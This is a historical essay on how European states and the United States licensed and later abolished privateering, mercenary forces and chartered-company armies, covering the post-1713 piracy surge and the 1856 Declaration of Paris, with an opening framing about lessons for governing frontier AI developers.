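# How states ended privateering, mercenary armies and chartered-company armies, and what this suggests for private AI developers

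## How states licensed private violence

From the thirteenth century to the nineteenth, European rulers fought many of their wars with forces they did not own. At sea they commissioned privateers, privately owned armed ships that captured enemy vessels and were funded by the proceeds. On land they hired mercenaries, soldiers who fought for pay for a state not their own. They also chartered companies to trade in Asia and the Americas, and let them raise armies. All of this was licensed violence, meaning force used by private parties with a state's formal permission. By about 1900 the states had withdrawn nearly all of these permissions. Governments that want control over frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may be able to learn from this history, but that depends first on what the states had licensed and on what terms.

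### A recent monopoly

The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state as the community that successfully claims, within a particular territory, a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force". He added that other institutions and individuals may use force only to the extent the state permits. A privateer with a valid commission therefore does not breach the monopoly as Weber worded it, because the state remains the source of the right to use force. Weber thought the modern state arose as monarchs expropriated the people who held the means of war, administration and finance in their own right. He considered the monopoly recent, since in the past many different institutions, beginning with the kin group, had used force as a matter of course.

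Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) dates states' full monopoly on force to about 1900, at least for force used beyond their own borders. By her figures, foreigners made up 54 percent of the British army in 1701 and 66 percent of the Prussian army in 1743, and French privateers took 2,100 English vessels between 1793 and 1796. She argues that definitions of the state in Weber's tradition confuse control over the use of force with ownership of the means, and that most of them leave out force used abroad. These distinctions matter because a ruler could disarm the nobles at home and still hire half the army from foreigners.

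### The privateer

According to Thomson, Henry III of England issued the first privateering commissions in 1243 and took half the proceeds. The letter of marque was originally a peacetime permit that let a merchant robbed by foreigners seize goods of equal value from the robbers' countrymen. The two practices soon merged, and the letter of marque became a government commission to capture enemy ships and cargo. Legally, its holder differed from a pirate only in that a state was responsible for his actions.

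Private investors bought and armed a privateering ship and chose its captain, and the owners and crew earned their income from captures. The government paid no wages but kept control through paperwork, which could be extensive, as the American rules of 1812 show.

The U.S. Congress declared war on Britain on 18 June 1812 and in the same act authorized the President to issue letters of marque. Eight days later, *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods* (1812) set the terms. An applicant first filed a signed statement giving the ship's name, tonnage and armament, the name and residence of every owner, and the intended size of the crew. The owners and commander then gave a bond for $5,000, or $10,000 if the ship carried more than 150 men, backed by at least two guarantors with no interest in the ship. The bond committed them to obey American law, treaties and instructions,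 and to pay for any damage the ship did in breach of them. The President could revoke the commission at will.

Privateer commanders received instructions with their commissions. The Continental Congress's *Instructions To The Commanders Of Private Ships Or Vessels Of War* (1776), for example, allowed them to take ships belonging to the inhabitants of Great Britain, but not ships bringing settlers, or arms for the American side. Commanders could not kill or torture anyone in cold blood, ransom prisoners, or sell any of the cargo before a court had ruled. They had to send the captured ship's master and papers to the judge, with an affidavit that nobody had added or removed a document. A commander who disobeyed lost his commission, faced a suit on his bond and owed damages to the injured party.

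Under the US act of 1812, a privateer captain had to keep a journal of every capture and every ship he met, and swear to its truth on reaching port. Customs officers counted his men and guns before they let him sail again. A captain who neglected or falsified the journal faced a $1,000 fine, half of which went to the informer. Crimes aboard privateers were tried in the same way as crimes in the navy.

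After a capture, the victor put a small prize crew aboard the beaten ship and sent it to a friendly port. There a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful and who received the proceeds. The privateer's owners opened the case with a libel, the written claim that begins an admiralty suit. According to *True, Publick and Notorious*, an article on privateering, they pleaded that a state of war existed, that they held a genuine letter of marque, and that the prize was enemy property. The owners of a merchant ship or its cargo might also appear, usually to argue their innocence (Steigelman, 2022, *The Promise and Perils of Prize Law*). The judge could condemn the prize, which made it the captors' property, or order its return. If the captor had acted without probable cause, an American court could also award damages, for which the privateer's owners, its commander and the vessel itself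 were all liable.

Once a court had condemned a prize, a federal marshal sold it at public auction within sixty days, under *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque* (1813). Duties and costs came out of the price first, then a commission of 1 percent that could not exceed $250. Suppose a privateer with 100 men brings in a merchantman, and ship and cargo fetch $40,000 (the prize and its costs are invented, the rates are not):

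| Step | Amount | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Auction price | | $40,000 |
| Customs duties and court costs, say | $9,750 | $30,250 |
| Commission, at its cap | $250 | $30,000 |
| 2 percent for a fund for widows, orphans and disabled crewmen | $600 | $29,400 |
| Owners' half | $14,700 | $14,700 |
| Officers' and crew's half | $14,700 | $0 |

The even split applied only where owners and crew had no written agreement. The crew's half comes to an average of $147 a man, though the navy's rules for prize money would divide it unequally. If the judge had found no probable cause, the owners would have received nothing and owed damages, which their $5,000 bond would not have capped.

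Sailors also had rights against their own side. In *Keane v. The Brig Gloucester*, an appeal from the Pennsylvania admiralty court, the judges held that a privateer's crew could sue for their shares.

Steigelman argues that if a judge questioned too many captures, captains would stop making them, and if he approved too many, he could start a war with a neutral country. Governments therefore pressured judges. In Jamaica in 1758, a newly arrived judge named Bullock tried to condemn Dutch ships that his predecessor had acquitted. He was rumored to have orders to do so, and he announced that he had a duty to increase the crown's revenue. The following year, an admiral wrote to tell him how to decide another case. Bullock named the admiral in open court and acquitted the ship, and the lieutenant governor suspended him.

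### Mercenaries

Scholars have no agreed definition of a mercenary, largely because nobody can reliably establish why a man enlists. Thomson therefore counts any enlisting in, or recruiting for, a foreign army as mercenarism, a definition that covers some very different contracts.

The simplest arrangement was the ordinary enlistment of individual foreigners. The army a foreigner joined paid, commanded and disciplined him. Frederick the Great of Prussia recruited men this way from as far away as Italy and Switzerland.

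A military contractor raised and supplied a whole force for a ruler, for profit, and often led it himself. The condottieri of Renaissance Italy worked this way. So did Wallenstein in the seventeenth century, on a far larger scale, with two thousand square miles of territory as a base for his army. Contemporaries suspected him of trying to found a state. The Grand Catalan Company, a force of some 6,500 men, had already done so. It entered the service of the duke of Athens, turned on him in 1311 and set up its own duchy, which lasted sixty-three years. A ruler without a comparable army had little means of holding a contractor to account.

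Subsidy troops were whole regiments that one ruler rented to another. The German states were the main suppliers. Dutch, English and Venetian money supported the army of Hesse-Cassel for almost forty years, and a landgrave who ruled there in the 1750s called his troops "our Peru", a reference to the source of Spain's silver. Britain used 18,000 mercenaries in the American War of Independence, including Hessians. The prince owned the regiments and collected the rent, while the hiring state chose the war. Both parties to the contract were governments, so an injured third party could complain to a government.

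### The chartered company

A chartered company was a trading business to which a state gave sovereign powers. Shareholders supplied the capital of the Dutch and English companies. The companies appointed their own governors and military officers, and paid for their wars chiefly out of trade in which the charter allowed them no competitor from home. The powers Thomson reports from four charters overlap heavily:

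| Company and charter | Powers of war | Powers of government |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, 1602 | Wage defensive war, build fortresses, enlist soldiers and sailors | Make treaties of peace and alliance |
| Dutch West India Company, 1621 | Make war on indigenous powers, maintain an army and navy | Make peace, hold courts, administer territory |
| English East India Company, 1661 | Make war on non-Christian rulers, build forts, export munitions | Make peace, try civil and criminal cases |
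| Hudson's Bay Company, 1670 | Employ armies and navies, build forts | Administer law, try all cases on the spot |

Companies could generally coin money as well. The Dutch companies were the most independent of the state, the English were less so, and the French and Portuguese were close to being state enterprises.

Chartered companies were the least accountable for abuses, since a company with its own courts tried its own people. Some leading investors sold their shares when the Dutch charter of 1602 gave the new company military powers, saying they had gone into business for peaceful trade. The military share of spending on voyages then rose from 30 percent under the merchants' earlier association to 50, 60 and even 70 percent under the new company.

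Defenders of the companies argued that forts and garrisons protected everyone who traded in a region, so without a monopoly, rivals would use the forts without paying for them and nobody would build any. The economists Anderson and Tollison replied that the forts served mainly to keep competitors out. They pointed out that the companies were selling cannon to the same peoples they claimed to need forts against. Thomson finds their reply convincing.

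### Who decides, who allocates, who owns

Thomson sorts all these arrangements by who decides to use force, how it is allocated, and who owns the soldiers and weapons. She calls allocation "authoritative" when troops are sent somewhere for political reasons, and "market" when they go to whoever pays.

| Who decides | Authoritative allocation | Market allocation | State ownership | Private ownership |
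|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | Troops lent to an ally | Troops leased to an ally | Modern standing army | Privateers |
| Private parties | International Brigades in Spain | Soldiers of fortune | Filibusters | Pirates |

Filibusters were private American expeditions of the nineteenth century, some of which used U.S. Army men and equipment. By 1900, in her account, states had eliminated every category except the loan to an ally and the standing army. She notes that private ownership of armaments continued after private ownership of armies ended.

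Chartered companies have no box in this table and are hard to place in it. They owned their forces, as a privateer's investors owned their ship. But a privateer could attack only enemies his government had named, while the Dutch West India Company's charter gave it part of the decision about whom to fight, by letting it start a war with an indigenous power on its own authority.

### Why rulers licensed force, and how they could stop

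Rulers were short of money, and their own subjects owed them little service. A feudal knight served about forty days a year and did not have to fight abroad, so a king who wanted an offensive war had to hire soldiers. Early modern states also lacked the resources to found colonies, and rich men would do it for them. The English crown also granted company charters because they brought in revenue that Parliament did not control.

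These states also lacked the salaried officials to run such ventures. Steigelman points out that tax collectors, prosecutors and jailers lawfully made private profits from their posts. Captains who fought for prize money were another example of this practice.

Licensing also let a ruler deny responsibility. James I's advisers told him that if Spain objected to the Virginia Company's settlement, he could blame the company: "It is but the attempt of private gentlemen". He could still claim the colony if it prospered.

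Rulers gave up control when they licensed private violence, and they could not easily regain it through stricter terms, because restrictions cut into the profits that attracted investors. In 1544, Henry VIII let privateers keep everything they seized, after rules that made them share with a string of officials had reduced their usefulness. Strict terms did not always deter investors, though. France imposed a bond of 15,000 livres and a minimum of six guns in 1681, yet French privateering peaked between 1689 and 1697, when war had shut down the ports' normal trade and left merchants with little else to invest in.

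A state that no longer wanted the bargain could respond in three broad ways. Prohibition outlaws the private capability without requiring the state to take it over. Absorption transfers the capability, including its people and assets, to the state. Regulated licensing leaves it in private hands on conditions such as vetting, bonds, inspection and penalties. In Thomson's terms, absorption changes who owns the capability, while regulated licensing keeps the owner but gives the state more control over decisions about its use. The American privateers of 1812 already worked under fairly strict regulated licensing, forty-four years before the European powers agreed to abolish privateering.

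## Privateers and sailors who turned to piracy after 1713

A privateer's commission ended with the war, but the ship, guns and crew remained. Britain fought France and Spain in the War of the Spanish Succession until the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713. Between 1716 and 1726, several thousand pirates attacked shipping across the Atlantic, according to Bialuschewski's *Pirates, Markets and Imperial Authority* (2008). Some of the first had held commissions from the British governor of Jamaica. Unemployment only partly explains this piracy. The common account is that the peace put tens of thousands of sailors out of work and that many turned pirate to make a living, but this does not account for the dates.

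### Sailors without work

The Royal Navy shrank from 49,860 men to 13,475 in the two years after the war, according to figures from the historian Marcus Rediker quoted in the online discussion *Royal Navy Renegades* (2005). HistoryNet, a popular history site, similarly reports that 36,000 sailors were discharged in the first 24 months of peace. Many of these men had little to live on, because the navy had run short of money during the war and paid them in IOUs, which they could sell only to loan sharks at a fraction of face value. Privateer owners tied up their ships and put the crews ashore in England and the Americas. With so many men looking for work, merchant captains halved wages, to between 22 and 28 shillings a month, according to Far Outliers' *European Peace Dividends, 1713* (2016).

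Bialuschewski's *Jacobite Pirates?* describes privateering as a major source of income for Jamaica's sailors during the war. In peacetime they might have lived by smuggling goods to Spanish America, but Spain commissioned coastguard ships, the guardacostas, to stop that trade. Spanish forces seized 38 Jamaican vessels in the first two years of peace. Jamaica's governor, Lord Archibald Hamilton, complained that guardacosta captains treated a single Spanish coin on board as proof of smuggling, although Spanish coins were the ordinary money of the British colonies.

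The Bahamas had no government. French and Spanish forces had sacked the settlements four times between 1703 and 1706, and the colony's private owners had then abandoned it. Wilson (2017), in *Pirates, Merchants, and Imperial Authority in the British Atlantic, 1716-1726*, traces how pirates came to use the main island, New Providence, and its harbor at Nassau. By 1714 three crews, whose leaders included Benjamin Hornigold, were raiding Spanish shipping from the islands in open boats that each carried about 25 men. The lieutenant governor of Bermuda estimated that they took at least £60,000 in eight months.

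Wilson thinks these men had probably served on privateers. They chose their targets as privateers did, and at first they mostly left British ships alone. Some of the Bahamas pirates declared that they had never consented to the peace with France and Spain. An English captain whom Hornigold stopped reported losing little except his crew's hats. The pirates explained that they had got drunk the night before and thrown their own overboard.

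### From the wrecks to Nassau

On 31 July 1715 a hurricane struck a Spanish treasure fleet off Florida. Ten of its eleven ships sank or ran aground, more than a thousand sailors died, and a cargo worth over £12 million lay on the seabed, much of it in shallow water. Crews from Jamaica, Bermuda and other colonies sailed to salvage it. John Balchen, a naval captain at Jamaica, lost ten of his own men to the salvage, "all mad to go a wrecking".

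Jamaican merchants asked Hamilton in June 1714 for protection against pirates, by which they meant the guardacostas. In November and December 1715, after news of the wrecks reached the island, Hamilton commissioned ten private ships with instructions to attack only pirates. Two of the captains, Henry Jennings and John Wills, went straight to Florida, raided the storehouse where Spanish salvagers kept the recovered treasure, and brought about 120,000 pieces of eight back to Jamaica in January 1716.

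Historians disagree about Hamilton's part in this. Several have treated the commissions as cover for a raid on the wrecks, and Bialuschewski calls them "ill-defined". Wilson argues that Hamilton knew the captains meant to salvage the wrecks and thought this lawful where no Spaniard was already at work, but that he did not authorize an attack on the Spanish camp. Hamilton was a part-owner of both ships, but he refused his share of the money because he had heard it came from the shore. The evidence for this refusal is fairly good, since it comes from testimony his enemies published against him. He did accept five bags of silver from another captain's prize, and later handed them to the island's council.

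Whatever he intended, the raid caused entanglement, in which private parties licensed by a state draw it into a dispute. An envoy from Havana demanded the money back and asked Hamilton to recall the ships. Hamilton warned him in February 1716 that a recall might keep the men from coming home and drive them to "desperate attempts of more pernicious consequence to the Crown". He suggested that the Spanish wait to prosecute until most of the ships had returned. The envoy agreed, then renewed his complaint. Wilson attributes the renewed complaint to a faction of Jamaican planters who wanted Hamilton's job for one of their own. In April Hamilton gave way and ordered every commissioned ship back to Jamaica. He also forbade British subjects to salvage the wrecks.

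The ships stayed away, as he had predicted. By November a Boston newspaper was reporting Jennings as a pirate off Cuba. The planters had meanwhile persuaded London to remove Hamilton, and his successor questioned one sailor after another and issued the first arrest warrants toward the end of the year. Wilson estimates that the proclamations cut off 500 or 600 seafarers, including many who had gone to the wrecks without a commission. They gathered in the Bahamas. Late in 1716 a Spanish force drove logwood cutters out of the Bay of Campeche, in Mexico, and some of them probably joined the seafarers there. In October 1717 a Philadelphia merchant heard that nearly 800 pirates were operating from New Providence.

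By July 1717 the pirates were robbing British ships from the Carolinas to Newfoundland. Most of the treasure within easy reach was gone, and Spanish guards had made the rest harder to recover. Wilson suggests that many crews also wanted larger, better-armed ships to hunt richer prizes farther away. Blackbeard, who seems to have learned piracy under Hornigold, soon commanded a former slave ship with 40 guns and 200 men, according to HistoryNet. The larger naval ships on colonial stations carried 30 to 40 guns, and the smaller ones 20 or 24.

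### Whether demobilization caused the piracy

Rediker and Mark Hanna, another historian of piracy, attribute the surge to mass unemployment after the peace. John Anderson and David Starkey argue more generally that recurrent wars unsettle the maritime labor market and so encourage piracy each time a war ends. The halved wages support them, as do Hornigold's raids, which began almost as soon as the war ended.

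The main difficulty with this explanation is timing. The navy had discharged most of its men by 1715, but the Bahamas had perhaps 75 pirates in 1714, if each of the three crews filled one boat, and their number grew about tenfold over the next three years. Discharged sailors may have spent the time living on their savings and looking for work, so the delay does not refute the explanation. But the growth closely followed the wrecks and Hamilton's proclamations, and the ten sailors who deserted Balchen for the wrecks already had jobs.

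Naval captains in the Caribbean could not fill their crews in 1716 and 1717, so there does not seem to have been a large surplus of sailors willing to take any work. HMS *Scarborough*, the warship at Barbados, had lost so many men to sickness and desertion that it could not sail against pirates until the governor paid to hire more. Wilson attributes the shortage to better pay on merchant ships and the chance of still better pay from piracy. This suggests that some men could have found work but chose piracy because the work paid poorly.

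In 1718 the governor of Jamaica, Nicholas Lawes, reported a claim that "want of Employment" was the chief reason so many sailors turned pirate. The complaint was that naval captains were carrying trade goods in the king's ships and undercutting merchants, who had to pay and feed their own crews. Unemployment among sailors in Jamaica therefore had little to do with the navy's discharges in Europe.

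Many pirates came from merchant ships, and Rediker himself stresses harsh discipline on merchant and naval vessels as a reason men turned pirate, which could drive out sailors who had work. This is weaker evidence against the effect of the peace than it looks, because sailors moved back and forth between merchant, naval and pirate ships (Mabee, 2009, *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*). A man who joined a pirate crew from a merchantman in 1717 may have left the navy in 1713, so his last job does not show whether the peace had made him a pirate.

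Wilson accepts that unemployment contributed to the surge in piracy but thinks it cannot explain the surge without the local conflicts in the Caribbean, and the dates support his view. Demobilization probably made crews easier to recruit. The wrecks then drew them to the same area, near an ungoverned harbor, and the proclamations gave them a reason not to go home.

Britain withdrew permission from private fighters twice, when wartime commissions lapsed in 1713 and when Hamilton recalled his captains in 1716. Both times, the men kept their skills and weapons. After 1713 only a few crews are known to have gone on raiding from the Bahamas, but the men recalled in 1716 faced prosecution and the loss of their plunder if they obeyed. They could go instead to New Providence, where merchants from Boston, Rhode Island, Virginia, Bermuda and the Carolinas came to sell them provisions and buy stolen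 goods. On this evidence, the danger in withdrawing a license depends heavily on what its holders can do next, and Hamilton recognized this before he issued the order.

### How Britain ended it

The government in London did little until May 1717, when Bristol's merchants, who sent 77 ships to the Caribbean that year, petitioned the king for protection. The Board of Trade, which advised on the colonies, recommended more warships, a pardon for pirates, and a fortified settlement on New Providence.

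**Naval patrols.** The navy had few ships to send. A war in the Baltic threatened its supply of timber and tar, and from 1716 to 1718 fewer than a fifth of its active ships served outside European waters. Those that reached the Caribbean suffered from disease and shipworm, and several captains preferred trading to chasing pirates. The *Scarborough* finally sailed in January 1717 with forty soldiers from Antigua's garrison and destroyed two pirate vessels at St. Croix, but most of the crews escaped. By 1722 an average of 24 warships were serving in the regions where pirates operated. Wilson finds that they had only one measurable success that year, although it was a large one.

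On 5 September 1717, George I offered a pardon to every pirate who surrendered within a year. Captain Vincent Pearse of HMS *Phenix* accepted the surrender of 209 men at New Providence in the spring of 1718. He reported that at least 20 of them had gone back to piracy, and Wilson is sure the real number was much higher.

The offer had two flaws. Governors could not grant the pardon until July 1718, so men who surrendered before then received only a promise. The offer also did not say whether they could keep their plunder, and the government's lawyers advised that its original owners could sue for it. Pirates told the governor of Bermuda that without their gains "we have ventured our necks for nothing". Jennings took the pardon and returned to Jamaica, where two French merchants sought compensation for their ships. One of them received the £1,500 bond that Jennings had given for his commission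 in 1715. Jennings appealed, arguing that the pardon covered his crimes, and got the bond back in December 1719. Many people in Jamaica said the case was the reason no more pirates had surrendered.

**Woodes Rogers.** The Board of Trade considered a settlement in the Bahamas essential, but the government would not pay for it, so private investors did. They called themselves the Co-partners for Settling the Bahamas and hoped to profit from developing the colony. The king appointed their leader, the famous privateer Woodes Rogers, as the first royal governor. Rogers reached Nassau on 26 July 1718 with four merchant ships, three naval ships, a garrison and materials to repair the fort.

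Wilson attributes much of the pardon's eventual success to this private venture, which gave former pirates other work and let them keep their plunder. The venture addressed the men's reasons for staying away, which Hamilton's recall had not. Rogers took away the pirates' base, but many left for North America, West Africa and the Indian Ocean, and attacks continued for several years.

**Trials and executions.** A 1700 statute let vice-admiralty courts in the colonies try pirates, so officials no longer had to send every suspect to England. A governor had to appoint the judges, however, and the Bahamas had no governor before Rogers. When Thomas Walker, a former judge there, caught a pirate around the start of 1715, he had to ship him to Jamaica for trial. The prisoner bribed the ship's mate and escaped.

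The largest executions came in 1722, after Captain Chaloner Ogle of the navy defeated Bartholomew Roberts's crew off the African coast. Roberts died in the fighting, and the authorities hanged 52 of his men. They hung eight of the bodies in chains on the hills around Cape Coast Castle, a slave-trading fort, where passing sailors could see them.

Historians differ on which of these measures mattered most. Bialuschewski argues that pirates could not last once colonial merchants stopped buying from them. Hanna also credits the colonists, who stopped supporting piracy as they gained legal trades of their own. Wilson objects that pirates who lost the established ports kept trading in places that no government patrolled. Mabee points to slower changes, such as the growth of navies that protected merchant shipping and the spread of trade between empires. Those changes may explain why private violence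 at sea declined over a century or more, but they are too gradual to explain why piracy rose and fell within ten years.

Wilson credits many small local measures rather than any single campaign. He includes some that caught nobody, arguing that each made piracy riskier. This is plausible but hard to test, because a sailor who decided against piracy usually left no record of the decision. One of his examples is Rhode Island, which fitted out two private vessels in 1722 to chase pirates. Governments still relied on private ships for this kind of work, and European powers kept licensing privateers in wartime until 1856.

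## The 1856 Declaration of Paris

On 16 April 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, seven European governments agreed in Paris to abolish privateering. One article of their declaration did this, and the other three dealt with the rights of neutral merchants, which Britain had resisted for generations. Historians disagree about why Britain gave way, and so about whether the declaration ended privateering or only recorded that it had already ended.

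### The arrangement of 1854

Britain and France went to war with Russia as allies in 1854, but they had opposite rules about neutral trade, as Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024) explain in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*. Britain decided what to seize by who owned the goods, and France by the flag of the ship carrying them. A Danish ship carrying Russian cargo would therefore lose it to a British warship but not to a French one. For the length of the war, Britain agreed not to seize enemy goods on neutral ships, and France agreed not to seize neutral goods on enemy ships. Both could still seize contraband, meaning arms and other supplies for the enemy's war effort.

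| Cargo | British rule before 1854 | French rule before 1854 | Allied rule from 1854 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy goods on a neutral ship | Capture | Exempt | Exempt |
| Neutral goods on an enemy ship | Exempt | Capture | Exempt |

The allies also announced that they would not commission privateers. Michael Crawford, a historian at the U.S. Naval History and Heritage Command, says Britain made its concessions because it feared what neutrals might do. Sweden and Denmark could hinder naval operations in the Baltic. American merchants would resent British searches for Russian cargo, and the United States might let Russian privateers use its ports and recruit its sailors. Lord Palmerston told Parliament in 1862 that harsher rules could have pushed the Americans into the war on Russia's side.

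The king of Prussia then suggested that every country renounce privateering for good. President Franklin Pierce turned the idea down in his annual message of 1854, but he wanted the allies' other concessions to become permanent. His secretary of state, William Marcy, signed a treaty with Russia that contained the new rules on neutral trade and did not mention privateers. Any other government could join it by a simple declaration. According to Jan Martin Lemnitzer, in *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us* (2014), the United States was trying to use maritime law to split the Anglo-French alliance. ("Brother Jonathan" was a nickname for the United States.)

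### The text and its terms

The drafting was hurried. On 11 April Lord Clarendon, the British foreign secretary, asked his French counterpart, Count Walewski, to send him a form of words by seven that evening so that he could forward it to Palmerston, by then prime minister. Britain agreed to the substance, he wrote, but "all the English lawyers are opposed", so the two of them had to be careful about the wording. The final text had four points:

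1. "Privateering is, and remains, abolished."
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods, except contraband, are safe from capture under an enemy flag.
4. A blockade binds neutrals only if the blockading force is really strong enough to prevent access to the enemy's coast.

Austria, France, Great Britain, Prussia, Russia, Sardinia and the Ottoman Empire signed the declaration. They invited all other governments to accede, provided they accepted all four points. They also promised to make no later agreement on neutral rights in wartime that did not rest on all four. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, a history of the American response, reports that nearly all the maritime nations soon joined. Crawford counts forty-five eventual accessions.

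The closing clause of the *Paris Declaration Respecting Maritime Law* made its rules binding only between governments that had acceded. Britain and France therefore could not license privateers against each other. The ban did not formally apply to a war between Britain and the United States, which stayed out, even though that was the war in which Britain had most to fear from privateers.

### What Britain bought

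Lemnitzer has made the fullest case that Britain had this war in mind all along. His *That Moral League of Nations against the United States* (2013) describes the Declaration as a package deal, in which Britain accepted broader neutral rights to get rid of privateering. The concession reversed centuries of British policy. A strong navy gains most from a wide right to seize enemy trade, and the second article let Britain's enemies move their goods safely under neutral flags.

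In his account, Britain made this concession because of the United States. The two countries had the world's largest merchant fleets, and in 1856 a war between them seemed close. The American navy was small and weak, but American owners could easily arm their merchant ships and send them against British trade around the world. John Hattendorf (2015), reviewing Lemnitzer's *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, describes these merchant ships as collectively the country's main strategic weapon. Most other countries had largely forgotten about privateering, so they would lose little by giving it up, and small neutral states would gain the trading rights they had long wanted. If enough countries signed, the Americans would be alone in defending privateering, and Britain and France hoped this would force them to give it up.

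Lemnitzer argues that the ban worked even though the United States did not sign, because it closed most of the world's ports to privateers. Captains could sell a prize only after a court had condemned it, so a captain across the ocean from home needed a friendly port nearby. During the American Revolution, captains took prizes into foreign harbors, and Benjamin Franklin sat as a judge in an American prize court in Paris (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015, *Privateers! Their History and Future*). Without such ports, a captain had to either burn the prize, which left him nothing to sell, or send it home under a small crew, with a fair chance that the enemy would recapture it on the way. So a government that stayed out of the Declaration kept its right to license privateers, but investors had much less reason to take up the licenses.

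Yeneroğlu and Budak give a version of the older explanation, that privateering had already become obsolete. After Trafalgar in 1805, Britain controlled the seas, and its blockades of French and American ports did more damage than its privateers. British trade was also growing, which gave British merchants more to lose from other countries' privateers. French privateers caused quarrels with neutral states, which closed their ports to them. Industrial growth then raised state revenues enough to pay for large navies in peacetime. On this view, by the middle of the century the major powers had no use for privateers and some reason to want them gone.

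Much of this is compatible with Lemnitzer's account. Yeneroğlu and Budak say only that privateering was obsolete for the major powers, and they treat the United States as an exception. Obsolescence explains why France and Austria could sign so easily. It is a weaker explanation for Britain, which would hardly have surrendered a valuable right at sea to abolish something nobody was going to use. A defender of the older view could reply that Britain had already made the concession in 1854 and would have angered every neutral by withdrawing it, so it gave up less in 1856 than it appears. But this does not explain why Britain insisted on tying neutral rights to the abolition of privateering, when it could have had the neutrals' goodwill by joining a treaty like Marcy's.

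The record is less clear on whether American privateers were as dangerous as London believed. In the War of 1812 they captured over a thousand British vessels, while the American navy captured about 250, and insurance rates rose as high as 30 percent. A typical privateer cost about $25,000 to fit out, and the owners of one, the Baltimore schooner *Comet*, received an estimated $220,000. But three-fifths of American privateering voyages brought in nothing, and by one estimate Britain lost only 2.5 percent of its merchant fleet to capture between 1793 and 1815. The British took 1,407 American vessels in the War of 1812, and the United States lost more customs revenue to the British blockade than it earned from privateering.

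Yeneroğlu and Budak conclude that privateers were a nuisance to both sides in the War of 1812 but did not decide it. This weakens the claim that privateering was a great weapon, but Lemnitzer's explanation requires only that British ministers feared privateering. They had some reason to, because British trade was much larger in 1856 than in 1812.

### The Marcy amendment

Marcy replied to the invitation in July 1856 that the United States would give up privateering if the other powers added a clause that also barred warships from capturing the private property of an enemy's citizens, except contraband. The clause, which became known as the Marcy amendment, covered ships as well as cargoes, so war on the high seas would have been left to government warships fighting one another.

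Marcy's argument, which Pierce had already made in 1854, was about unequal navies. When two countries have large merchant fleets but only one has a large navy, privateers let each attack the other's trade. If the two countries abolish only privateering, the one with the navy can still capture merchant ships, and the other has little means of responding. The Declaration would have put the United States in the weaker position in any war with Britain. To avoid this, the United States would have had to build a large fleet, and Marcy objected that permanent navies and armies were a burden on taxpayers and "dangerous to civil liberty".

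The argument suited American interests, but it was already decades old when Marcy made it. Franklin had tried to include immunity for merchant ships in the peace treaty with Britain after the Revolution. In 1785 the United States and Prussia agreed that neither would license privateers against the other or seize the other's unarmed merchant ships. The usual justification was that war on land had come to spare private property and war at sea should do the same. Franklin and Thomas Jefferson also held that merchants, like farmers, served mankind in general rather than one nation.

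American governments were not wholly consistent about this. When the Prussian treaty came up for renewal in 1797, the secretary of state told his envoy, John Quincy Adams, to have the ban on privateers removed, because privateers were the country's chief means of hurting a maritime enemy. In 1823, as secretary of state himself, Adams proposed to Britain, France and Russia that they abolish both privateering and the capture of merchant ships by navies. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not act without Britain, and the talks with Britain failed. From then until the First World War, except during the Civil War, American governments made much the same offer to give up privateers if navies also left merchant ships alone.

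France, Prussia and the Netherlands favored Marcy's amendment, and merchants in the German port of Bremen campaigned for it so effectively that they nearly isolated Britain, according to Hattendorf. Britain had no reason to accept the amendment, which would have stopped its navy from capturing enemy merchant ships at sea, a far larger loss than the one it had accepted in April. James Buchanan became US president in March 1857 and suspended the negotiations, on the ground that the amendment did not protect the United States against commercial blockades.

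Some Americans objected that the Constitution gives Congress the power to grant letters of marque. Crawford reports that lawyers at the time came to regard the objection as untenable. Nearly every treaty limits some power the Constitution grants, and Congress could still override the treaty with a later statute.

### The Confederate privateers

The Declaration's first serious test came five years later, in the American Civil War. On 17 April 1861 Jefferson Davis, president of the seceding Southern states, invited applications for letters of marque against Northern shipping. One week later the American secretary of state, William Seward, instructed his ministers in Europe to accept the Declaration's original four points, without Marcy's amendment if necessary.

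Seward hoped to use the treaty against the South. If the United States joined and the other powers still regarded the Southern states as part of the country, the ban on privateering would cover the Confederacy too, and Confederate privateers would have no lawful commission. But Britain had declared itself neutral in May, which meant recognizing the Confederacy as a belligerent, with the ordinary rights of a party to a war. Those rights included licensing privateers, because the Confederacy had not joined the Declaration.

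On 18 May, Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, offered to accede to the Declaration on behalf of the United States. The foreign secretary, Lord Russell, seemed to want the matter settled in Washington, but the British minister there turned out to have no authority to settle it. In July, Adams and Russell agreed on a text in London, and France was to sign a matching one at the same time. On 19 August, Russell wrote to Adams that he meant to state, on signing, that Britain was undertaking nothing that had any bearing, "direct or indirect", on the conflict inside the United States. France had insisted on the same reservation. Adams refused to sign on those terms, and Seward supported him.

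In his explanation of 28 August, Russell wrote that the United States regarded Southern privateers as pirates and might later claim that any country that signed the convention had to do the same. Britain regarded them as the armed ships of a belligerent. Without a clear statement, he argued, each government would end up accusing the other of bad faith.

In an essay published in 1891, Henry Adams, the minister's son and private secretary, accused Russell of deceit from the first interview onward. He argued that Russell wanted to keep the United States out of the Declaration so that Britain could one day resume seizing enemy goods on neutral ships. His brother, Charles Francis Adams Jr., took a similar view in 1900 but abandoned it in 1912 after further study.

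Russell's explanation is enough to account for the reservation, since a neutral government could hardly promise to hunt down one side's ships. Henry Adams did have a fair complaint about how the talks began. Before Charles Francis Adams made his offer, Britain and France had agreed to ask both sides in the Civil War to observe only the articles on neutral goods, even though in 1856 they had insisted that nobody could accept the Declaration in part. They were willing to leave the ban on privateering aside to protect their own trade.

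With no help from Europe, the Union prosecuted Confederate privateers in its own criminal courts, on the ground that the Confederacy was not a state and could not license anyone. Federal prosecutors tried the crew of the captured schooner *Savannah* for piracy in New York in October 1861, but the jury could not agree. A Philadelphia jury convicted a man from the privateer *Jefferson Davis* that same month. In response, the Confederate government chose captured Union officers by lot and threatened to hang them if the privateersmen were hanged. Early in 1862 the Union gave way and began to hold the crews as prisoners of war.

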